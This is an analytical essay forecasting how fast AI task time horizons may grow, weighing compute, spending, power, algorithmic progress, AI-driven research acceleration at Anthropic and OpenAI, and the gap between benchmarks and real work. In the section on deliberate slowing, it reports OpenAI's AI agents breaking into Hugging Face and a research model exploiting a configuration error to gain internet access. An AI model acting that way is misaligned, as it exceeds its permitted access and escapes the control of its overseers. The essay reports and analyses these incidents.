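AI resembles chips, chemicals and solar modules in that its measured progress is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But METR's record starts in 2019 and would be too short for the sample that Nagy and colleagues used. They also required a unit that stayed the same over time, such as a kilowatt-hour. METR has changed its task suite, and it measures the length of tasks that models can complete rather than the cost of a fixed task.

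AI's trend is also much faster than any in Farmer and Lafond's sample. AI's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, while the fastest trend in the sample, the cost of DNA sequencing, halved about every ten months. Farmer and Lafond found that faster trends are usually more erratic, with yearly fluctuations almost proportional to the rate of improvement.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in a five-year AI forecast. The price of a transistor was among the steadier fast trends, with yearly fluctuations about half as large as its average yearly change. If AI's fluctuations are proportionally the same, then at three doublings a year they would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 doublings. With seven years of data, the formula multiplies this by 3.8 for a five-year forecast, giving a standard deviation of 5.4 doublings. The central forecast is 15 doublings,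 with a 95 percent band from about 4 to 26.

| | Doublings in five years | Horizon, starting from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 4 | about four working months |
| Centre | 15 | about 650 work-years |
| High end | 26 | more than a million work-years |

This calculation uses fluctuations from another technology, applies a formula tested on prices to a measure of task length, and takes the recent four-month doubling time as its central estimate. Still, it shows that premise 2 could fail badly without any stall. A trend as regular as the transistor's could produce only four doublings in five years, which would be unlucky but not extraordinary by the standards of past technologies.

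More seriously, past data rarely show what drives a trend. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grows exponentially while costs fall exponentially, which makes Moore's and Wright's laws almost impossible to tell apart. For example, if a price falls by 10 percent a year while total production doubles every three years, the price also falls by 27 percent per doubling of production, so both laws fit the data equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

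The two laws make different predictions once production stops growing exponentially. If output levels off, total past production takes longer and longer to double. Moore's law still predicts a 10 percent fall in price every year, while Wright's law predicts smaller and smaller annual falls. AI spending and computing power have likewise grown exponentially throughout METR's record, so the record provides no data on how fast ability would improve if they grew more slowly. If ability depends on accumulated effort rather than on time, premise 2 is mainly a forecast about how fast developers can keep increasing those inputs.

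## Whether money, chips and power can keep growing

Computing power, or compute, is one of the inputs developers have to keep increasing. More compute requires more chips, electricity and money.

### What has driven progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers also use experimental compute to test new methods and inference compute to run the finished model. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of inference recurs with every task. If a model manages longer tasks only by generating ten times as much reasoning, each answer costs about ten times as much.

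Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, "effective compute" grows fifteenfold.

Models also need data. Toby Ord points out in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that each year's new books and scientific papers add little to the text people have already written. Reinforcement learning gets around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own training data by attempting thousands of problems and keeping the solutions that pass a check. Most work has no such check. Ord gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one.

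The research workforce has also grown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year.

This growth in compute improves models less than its size might suggest. Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, that would take eight and a half years. The returns look better when measured by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that with the same algorithms, a 1 percent increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent. By that estimate, a millionfold increase would make the horizon about 530 times longer.

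### Five more years of each input

The table compounds recent growth rates over five years.

| Input | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5 times | 3,125 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times | 243 times |
| Power of the largest clusters | 2 times | 32 times |
| Capital spending of the four largest companies | 1.77 times | 17 times |
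| OpenAI's staff | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| Computing per dollar | 1.4 times | 5 times |

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $12.6 trillion a year. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and about a quarter of it goes into investment, so the four companies would be spending about 40 percent as much as the whole world invests today.

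The largest clusters today, groups of chips that work together on a training run, draw about a gigawatt. Five doublings would raise that to about 32 gigawatts, and a cluster that size running all year would use about 280 terawatt-hours. That is about 30 percent of the 945 or so terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency forecast in 2025 for all the world's data centres in 2030.

The growth rates in the table are also hard to reconcile with one another. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, fivefold annual growth in training compute requires spending on the largest run to grow about 3.6-fold a year, or 580-fold in five years. At its present rate of 77 percent a year, total spending would grow only 17-fold. Companies would have to make up the remaining factor of 33 by using a larger share of their chips for one run or by training for longer. If the largest run now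 uses 6 percent of the world's AI chips, closing the gap would require using all of them and training for twice as long. So training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year, even if total spending keeps growing at its present rate.

Chip production also sets a limit. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2025 that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but that making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. The fivefold increase was feasible because phones still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity. At constant chip prices, a 17-fold rise in spending would buy 17 times as many chips, which is between those two estimates.

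### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is experimental compute. *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. Extra experiments help more when λ is larger. A larger β means improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which also happened with chips.

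Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so efficiency must grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

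where γ is the 0.45 percent gain in the horizon from 1 percent more training compute. The growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of a fourfold yearly increase is a twofold one.

Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, which is close to the long-run trend. The doubling time rises to 13.6 months if compute grows only twofold a year.

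Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families in which the algorithms stay the same while the compute varies. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less so after a correction for how efficiently developers had trained them. The researchers consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two model families.

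They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute keeps to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. The model projects that AI systems will reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown begins. If the returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling-off may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

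Those dates already look too late. According to press accounts, the best models reached a 50 percent time horizon of one working week in November 2026. A working month is two doublings further, which would take until early 2029 even at 13.6 months each. The forecasting model starts from a trend of doubling every seven months, and the horizon has since grown faster. With a γ of 0.45 and training compute growing fivefold a year, a four-month doubling time would require algorithms to become about 20 times as efficient every year. Either algorithms have improved far faster than most estimates, or added compute now lengthens the horizon more than it did for older models.

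Horizon growth could still track compute growth from the new starting point. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for two more years and compute growth then halves. The doubling time becomes eight months, and the five years contain 10.5 doublings instead of 15. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon ends at 29 work-years rather than 650. If compute growth instead falls to a quarter of its old rate, the horizon ends at six work-years. A slowdown in late 2028 would remove most of the growth in the five-year forecast but still leave models able to do tasks that take an expert years.

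The model's most disputable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on researchers. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing at its past rate, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve the algorithms without needing much more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops being accurate if such a loop begins.

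### Why growth may slow before or around 2030

80,000 Hours expects growth to run into limits around 2028 to 2032, including limits on money and electricity. In 2025 it expected the largest training runs to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which companies with yearly profits of $50 to 100 billion could afford. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions in investment, and the one after that would require trillions. It also estimated that AI chips would use at least 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many chips would need 40 percent.

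It also expects a shortage of talented researchers, because steady algorithmic progress needs an ever larger workforce. Slower compute growth would mean those researchers could run fewer experiments. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50 percent a year instead of tripling, an advance that now takes two and a half years would take almost seven. In this account, AI has to start paying for its own growth, or doing much of the research, before these limits take effect.

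Growth could slow before companies reach any physical limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns would expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each step would take longer than the last. Companies' 2026 spending plans showed no sign of such caution.

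Ord expects a slowdown even earlier. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), he predicted appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. One of his reasons is that expanding reinforcement learning has added little to total compute, which will change once it is a large part of the budget. He thought developers could increase the compute for it about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. If pretraining uses 10 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses one, the first tenfold increase raises the total from 11 units to 20, but the second raises it to 110.

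In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord added that some of the early growth in compute came from switching existing chip capacity to AI, which companies can do only once. New factories take years to build. He defines transformative AI as systems powerful enough to take over the world and to double the pace of science. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from about three years to more than 100.

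Ord also warns that METR's chart may not show a slowdown clearly. The chart leaves out the cost of running a model, so developers can keep the line rising by spending more on each task. The time horizon could then keep doubling while fewer and fewer long tasks are worth giving to a model.

He expected a little slowing in 2026 too, but the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update gives no sign of it. OpenAI's figures also show that pretraining began improving again after it had seemed to stall. Neither result tests his main prediction, which is about 2027 and later.

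### Revenue and cheaper ability

One reply to these arguments is that AI can pay for its own expansion. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, all well above the growth in capital spending. Investors are also willing to fund the expansion. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is about a ninth of what the four largest companies planned to spend that year.

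But revenue can't keep growing this fast for five years either. Even at the 2024 rate, every $100 billion of revenue would become about $34 trillion, more than a quarter of today's world output. Revenue growth makes a funding shortage in 2027 or 2028 less likely, but it is much weaker evidence against one in 2031.

Growth also has to remain worth paying for. A participant in the discussion with Ord considered the case in which a task twice as long is worth twice as much. Doubling the horizon would then justify at most doubling the cost, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it takes 4.6 times the training compute if algorithms stay the same. The participant thought this assumption about value too simple, since longer tasks may be worth much more per hour. Better algorithms also reduce the cost of each doubling.

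Compute prices suggest that demand is strong and supply is already tight. Todd reports that they usually fall by about 30 percent a year but rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026, leaving them almost 50 percent higher than if the usual decline had continued. Higher prices give chipmakers a reason to expand, but until they do, each dollar buys less computing. Todd also thought that Anthropic couldn't sustain its growth in the first quarter of 2026, partly because there wasn't enough compute.

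Another reply is that ability gets cheaper even when spending doesn't rise. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware improves 1.4-fold. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year while AI investment stays at a fixed share of the economy. At that rate, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years and about 1,300-fold over five years.

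Whether this reply works depends on what drives algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year while spending stays flat, Whitfill and colleagues' γ gives 4.7 doublings of the horizon in five years. If their improvement slows along with compute growth, as the full model assumes, the horizon doubles only about twice. Scaling both results up to match the recent trend of one doubling every four months gives roughly eight doublings in the first case and fewer than four in the second. The horizon keeps growing in every case, but falls well short of the 15 doublings that five more years of that trend would produce.

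The threefold figure is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 37 times. Over five years, the low end gives a 28-fold gain, the central estimate about 560-fold and the high end about 70 million-fold. They attribute to algorithms whatever growth in the horizon training compute doesn't explain. Their estimate therefore has the advantage of including improvements made after pretraining, but any error in γ also changes it. The range is too wide to say with confidence how far algorithmic progress could make up for a shortage of chips.

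### Deliberate slowing

Developers or governments could decide to slow AI progress, as some developers did in 2026, but many forecasts assume that it will be as fast as technically possible.

OpenAI paused training after its AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI now requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent.

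On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work did not progress enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which makes up for part of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

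A single delay of this length hardly changes a five-year forecast. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, so losing it would shorten the final horizon by 21 percent. Losing six weeks every year would shorten it by about 70 percent. METR's trend follows the best model from any company, so a delay at one developer matters less if its rivals carry on. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

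A lasting limit on the rate of progress would matter far more. Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, lists a limit on yearly capability gains as one possible rule. If such a rule let the horizon double once a year, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to about eight working months in five years.

Amodei rejects a complete halt as unworkable and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He proposes laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve too. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities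 improve. If companies kept to such limits, systems far beyond the best human experts might not appear within five years even if developers knew how to build them.

As of early December 2026, both plans are only proposals. OpenAI's plan does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The plan would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, the leading developers are unlikely to agree easily on how to pace AI. Each has a commercial reason to keep going if it suspects the others will.

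## Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of the next models. If that help keeps growing, AI could keep improving at the present rate, or faster, even while spending and the supply of chips grow more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues' compute model leaves out this possibility. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would be better still.

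### A simple model of the loop

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute. *L* is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponents λ and β have the same roles as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, with labour in place of experimental compute. λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β.

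Doubling the research labour multiplies this growth rate by 2^λ. Each doubling of efficiency then divides it by 2^β, as the easier improvements run out. After λ/β doublings, the two effects cancel. This ratio, *r*, is therefore the number of software doublings that one doubling of research labour buys before progress falls back to its old rate. (Ord uses the letter for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but both are above 1 in the same cases.)

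Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so every doubling of *A* also doubles *L*. If *r* is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for new ideas being harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the one before; if *r* is below 1, each takes longer. The table uses a β of 0.5 and an assumed four months for the first doubling.

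| *r* | Time for the sixth doubling | Doublings of efficiency in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 months | 10.5 |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 15 |
| 1.2 | 2.8 months | unlimited |

With *r* at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity just before the five years end. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and assumes that some limit would apply first. But the equation could still describe a large rise in efficiency before that limit, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve.

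Nobody has a firm estimate of *r* for AI research. Whitfill and colleagues' figure of 0.95 for OpenAI is a ratio of the same kind, but for experimental compute rather than labour. Even if it applied to labour, it would be too close to 1 to establish which row of the table is right.

A loop with *r* below 1 still matters if the supply of chips keeps growing. In the same equation, software then grows at a steady rate, doubling *r*/(1 − *r*) times for each doubling of compute. That is once if *r* is 0.5 and four times if *r* is 0.8. Such a loop adds to the gains from growing compute but can't replace them, so slower growth in the chip supply would slow software progress too.

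The doublings in the table are of efficiency, not of the time horizon. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that a 1 percent gain in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 percent, 15 doublings of efficiency would give fewer than seven doublings of the horizon. Ord points out that the equation describes a "labour explosion", with more and more AI researchers, and not an explosion of intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. The model can't be used to estimate how much faster that would make progress.

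### Experiments and training runs

Research also needs experiments, and more AI researchers don't supply more chips to run them on. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of AI research is roughly proportional to

(speed of research labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

By this formula, doubling the labour without adding compute makes research only 1.46 times as fast, which is equivalent to 0.55 doublings of total research input. For the loop to accelerate on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of total input would then have to produce more than 1.8 doublings of software, rather than more than one, so an *r* of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

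More efficient software may also let experiments use less compute. If the compute needed for every experiment fell at the same rate as the software improved, the threshold would return to 1. This is plausible for small tests of a new method but less so for the largest training runs, which developers do because some effects show up only at full scale. The true threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8.

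A second limit is what Ord calls the generation time, the time from one AI system to the better one it helps build. If every generation takes three months, five years contain 20 generations. Each can bring a larger improvement than the last, but the total after 20 finite improvements is still finite. A vertical asymptote, where the curve goes to infinity at a definite date, requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Infinitely many generations can then fit into a limited time, like the doublings that each take 10 percent less time than the last, and even a small fixed gain per generation adds up without limit.

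Ord concludes that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time. He also finds that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, if the rate of change is proportional to *A* × log *A*, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If a quantity has doubled four times and its logarithm doubles every year, it will have doubled eight times after one year and 128 times after five. The usual equation, in which the rate of change is proportional to a power of *A*, can't produce this, because any power above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. The date in a forecast of an AI "singularity" may therefore result from the choice of formula.

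Even without an asymptote, 20 generations in five years, each doubling ability, would exceed the 15 doublings in premise 2. That would require a new generation every three months, and generations at Anthropic may already be shorter. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Training runs can overlap, though, and these dates don't show how much each model contributed to the next.

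### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

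This study's main measurement is a 1.9-fold faster rise in Anthropic's capabilities index (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from this and the redacted evidence that the pace has roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the guess implies that without AI it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. People still direct the work, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR saw signs, however, that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

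Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data over the following 12 months. But METR is not confident in this assessment, and its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if the assessment is correct, it covers only the first of the five years in premise 2, before forecasters expect most of the limits on money and electricity.

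Outsiders can't check it either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks along with most of the other key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment for the most important part of the case. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

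Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development rose during 2026. In April, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview said that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. By September, according to Mowshowitz, the card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

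### Other explanations for the speed-up

The ratio depends on the earlier growth rate as much as on the recent one. If a company's index used to rise by 8 points a year and now rises by 15, growth is 1.9 times as fast. If the true earlier rate was 11 points, the ratio is only 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, or that the measurements may have understated it. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's possible explanations for this drop include understated early scores and Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

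A company that starts behind its rivals can also improve faster than they do, because adopting methods that others have already shown to work is quicker than discovering them. That would raise its measured growth without any help from AI, but only until it caught up. The 1.4 estimate may therefore be the better guide for the best model from any company, which is what METR's time-horizon trend follows.

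If progress sped up from a four-month doubling time by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the horizon would double 21 times in five years instead of about 28.5 and end up about 180 times shorter. Even the lower factor gives more doublings than premise 2 requires, as long as the faster pace lasts.

Faster growth in other inputs could also explain part of the speed-up. METR ruled out only a faster rise in training compute, so Anthropic could have hired more researchers, bought more data or run more experiments. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It had access to headcount figures when it made its 80 percent guess. If that guess is much too high, continuing at the new pace for five years would also require hiring and spending to keep growing at the higher rate.

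The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. This affects the loop itself as well as its measurement. Much of AI development, such as making a training run faster, is easy to check, and models that improve at it will speed up that part of the research. Choosing which expensive experiment to run is harder to check, and a model can gain many points on the index without getting better at choosing experiments.

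METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, more automation could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

### From more code to faster research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated AI's contribution from a different kind of data. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much more research that represents, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job. In his simplest model, the increase in a researcher's output is

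*U* = *M*^*b*

where *M* is the increase in code and *b* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *b* at one half, *U* is 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code.

The answer hardly changes if code and other work are poor substitutes for each other. Researchers whose coding got faster would then spend less time on it and more on the work that limited their output. For total code to still rise eightfold, coding must have become extremely fast, and the time this freed would raise their output almost as much. If the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, making extra code useless without more of everything else, sensible researchers would never have produced more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise is therefore some evidence against a strict bottleneck within the researcher's own job.

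The amount of code written is weaker evidence of a speedup if much of the code is padding. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.8 brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. People may also write tools they wouldn't have bothered with before, or use AI because they enjoy it. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

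Greenblatt's formula estimates how much faster research goes when researchers produce more. If their output is 2.8 times as high and compute is unchanged, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output. METR's figures imply that AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, a factor of about 1.7, close to Kwa's result. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates aren't independent because both start from Anthropic's data, and the exponents in the formula are guesses.

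Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls in October, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Even if the answers were accurate, research would be only 3.9 times as fast under the formula.

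Under the same formula, if the pace rises from 1 to 2 and researchers then get no additional help, it stays at 2, and the trend line is steeper but still straight. To raise the pace by another 46 percent, AI would have to double researchers' output again. Kwa adds that compute has been tripling every year, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually. If compute growth slows, AI has to make up the difference before it can raise the pace.

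### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published comparable measurements on 18 November 2026, and they show a much smaller increase in pace than METR found for Anthropic, whose pace had nearly doubled. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is about 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the frontier, though the two versions of the index may differ.

An average over more than a year could hide a recent jump. If OpenAI's models had gained 14 points a year until the pace doubled, about two and a half months at the doubled pace would have raised the average to 16.4. The figure is therefore consistent with a speed-up like the one at Anthropic but isn't evidence of one. Over five years, 16.4 points a year would add 82 points, compared with 70 at Epoch AI's rate. At five points per doubling of the horizon, the 12-point difference is 2.4 doublings, which would make the final horizon about five times as long.

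OpenAI's use of agents has grown far faster than its index. Between May and October, the work that agents did for each researcher per calendar day rose from half of an eight-hour working day to 5.7 such days, which is three and a half doublings. Agents' success rate on delegated tasks also rose. If agent hours were close substitutes for researcher hours, the index should have risen sharply. The effect may be delayed, because research done in October goes into models that come out months later. But OpenAI had warned in September that the overall pace would probably not rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments, since research has many potential bottlenecks.

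The company also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Under Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.3 times as fast, and the answer about compute gives about 1.2. Both estimates are well below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for Anthropic. They deserve no more weight than Anthropic's polls, because the question was hypothetical and covered a short period in which a team might find it hard to change how it works. Still, people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when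 asked how productive they feel.

### Who supplies the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the key ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people, though models had helped implement them.

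For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

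These are a few people's accounts of their own work, and they may underrate or overrate a tool they use all day. Even so, the accounts suggest that AI had only begun to contribute ideas, and only in one part of the work. According to McCandlish, METR similarly found at Anthropic that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. As long as people make those contributions, the number of good researchers limits how fast AI can speed up its own development, and that number can't double every few months. Some OpenAI staff complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close review. One thought he was still better at judging ideas but had no confidence that he would stay ahead for long.

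How soon that changes matters because *r* governs the pace only once AI does most of the research. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. An extrapolation of a percentage over a few months is weak evidence, especially for the last and hardest part of the work. But if he were right, almost four of the five years would remain.

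Here the simple model starts at the end of 2027, with a fixed number of chips and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes four months. By late 2031, efficiency has doubled about 9 times if *r* is 0.8 and about 22 times if *r* is 1.2. In the faster case, it would be doubling in less than four weeks by the end. Developers would then need to build each new generation within weeks, or get several doublings out of every generation.

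## Benchmark tasks compared with real work

AI can speed up its own development only if models that do better on tests also become more useful to the people who build them. This is premise 3 applied to one job, AI development. AI companies can check whether this happens, because their researchers now give agents real tasks every day.

### How a test task differs from a job

In one of METR's longer tasks, a programmer speeds up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor. emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the time for a human specialist at about eight hours. The goal is clear, and a timer shows whether the program got faster. In a job, someone would also have to decide whether the program was worth speeding up, and colleagues would have to understand the new version well enough to maintain it.

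In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR said it was unclear what benchmark scores mean in the real world. Witkin, in a critique in Transformer, quotes several differences METR listed between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Few tasks punish mistakes, so an agent that breaks something can usually try again, even though an engineer who deletes customers' data may not get a second chance.

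METR's tasks also need no prior knowledge of a codebase, and none involves talking to a person. METR therefore can't say whether a model with a three-year time horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. Lee adds that goals at work may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

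Some differences put models at a disadvantage on benchmarks. METR's tests don't let an agent ask what a vague request means or get a correction halfway through, as it could at work.

Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect how many hours a job takes, so even in software, longer tasks may not always be harder for AI.

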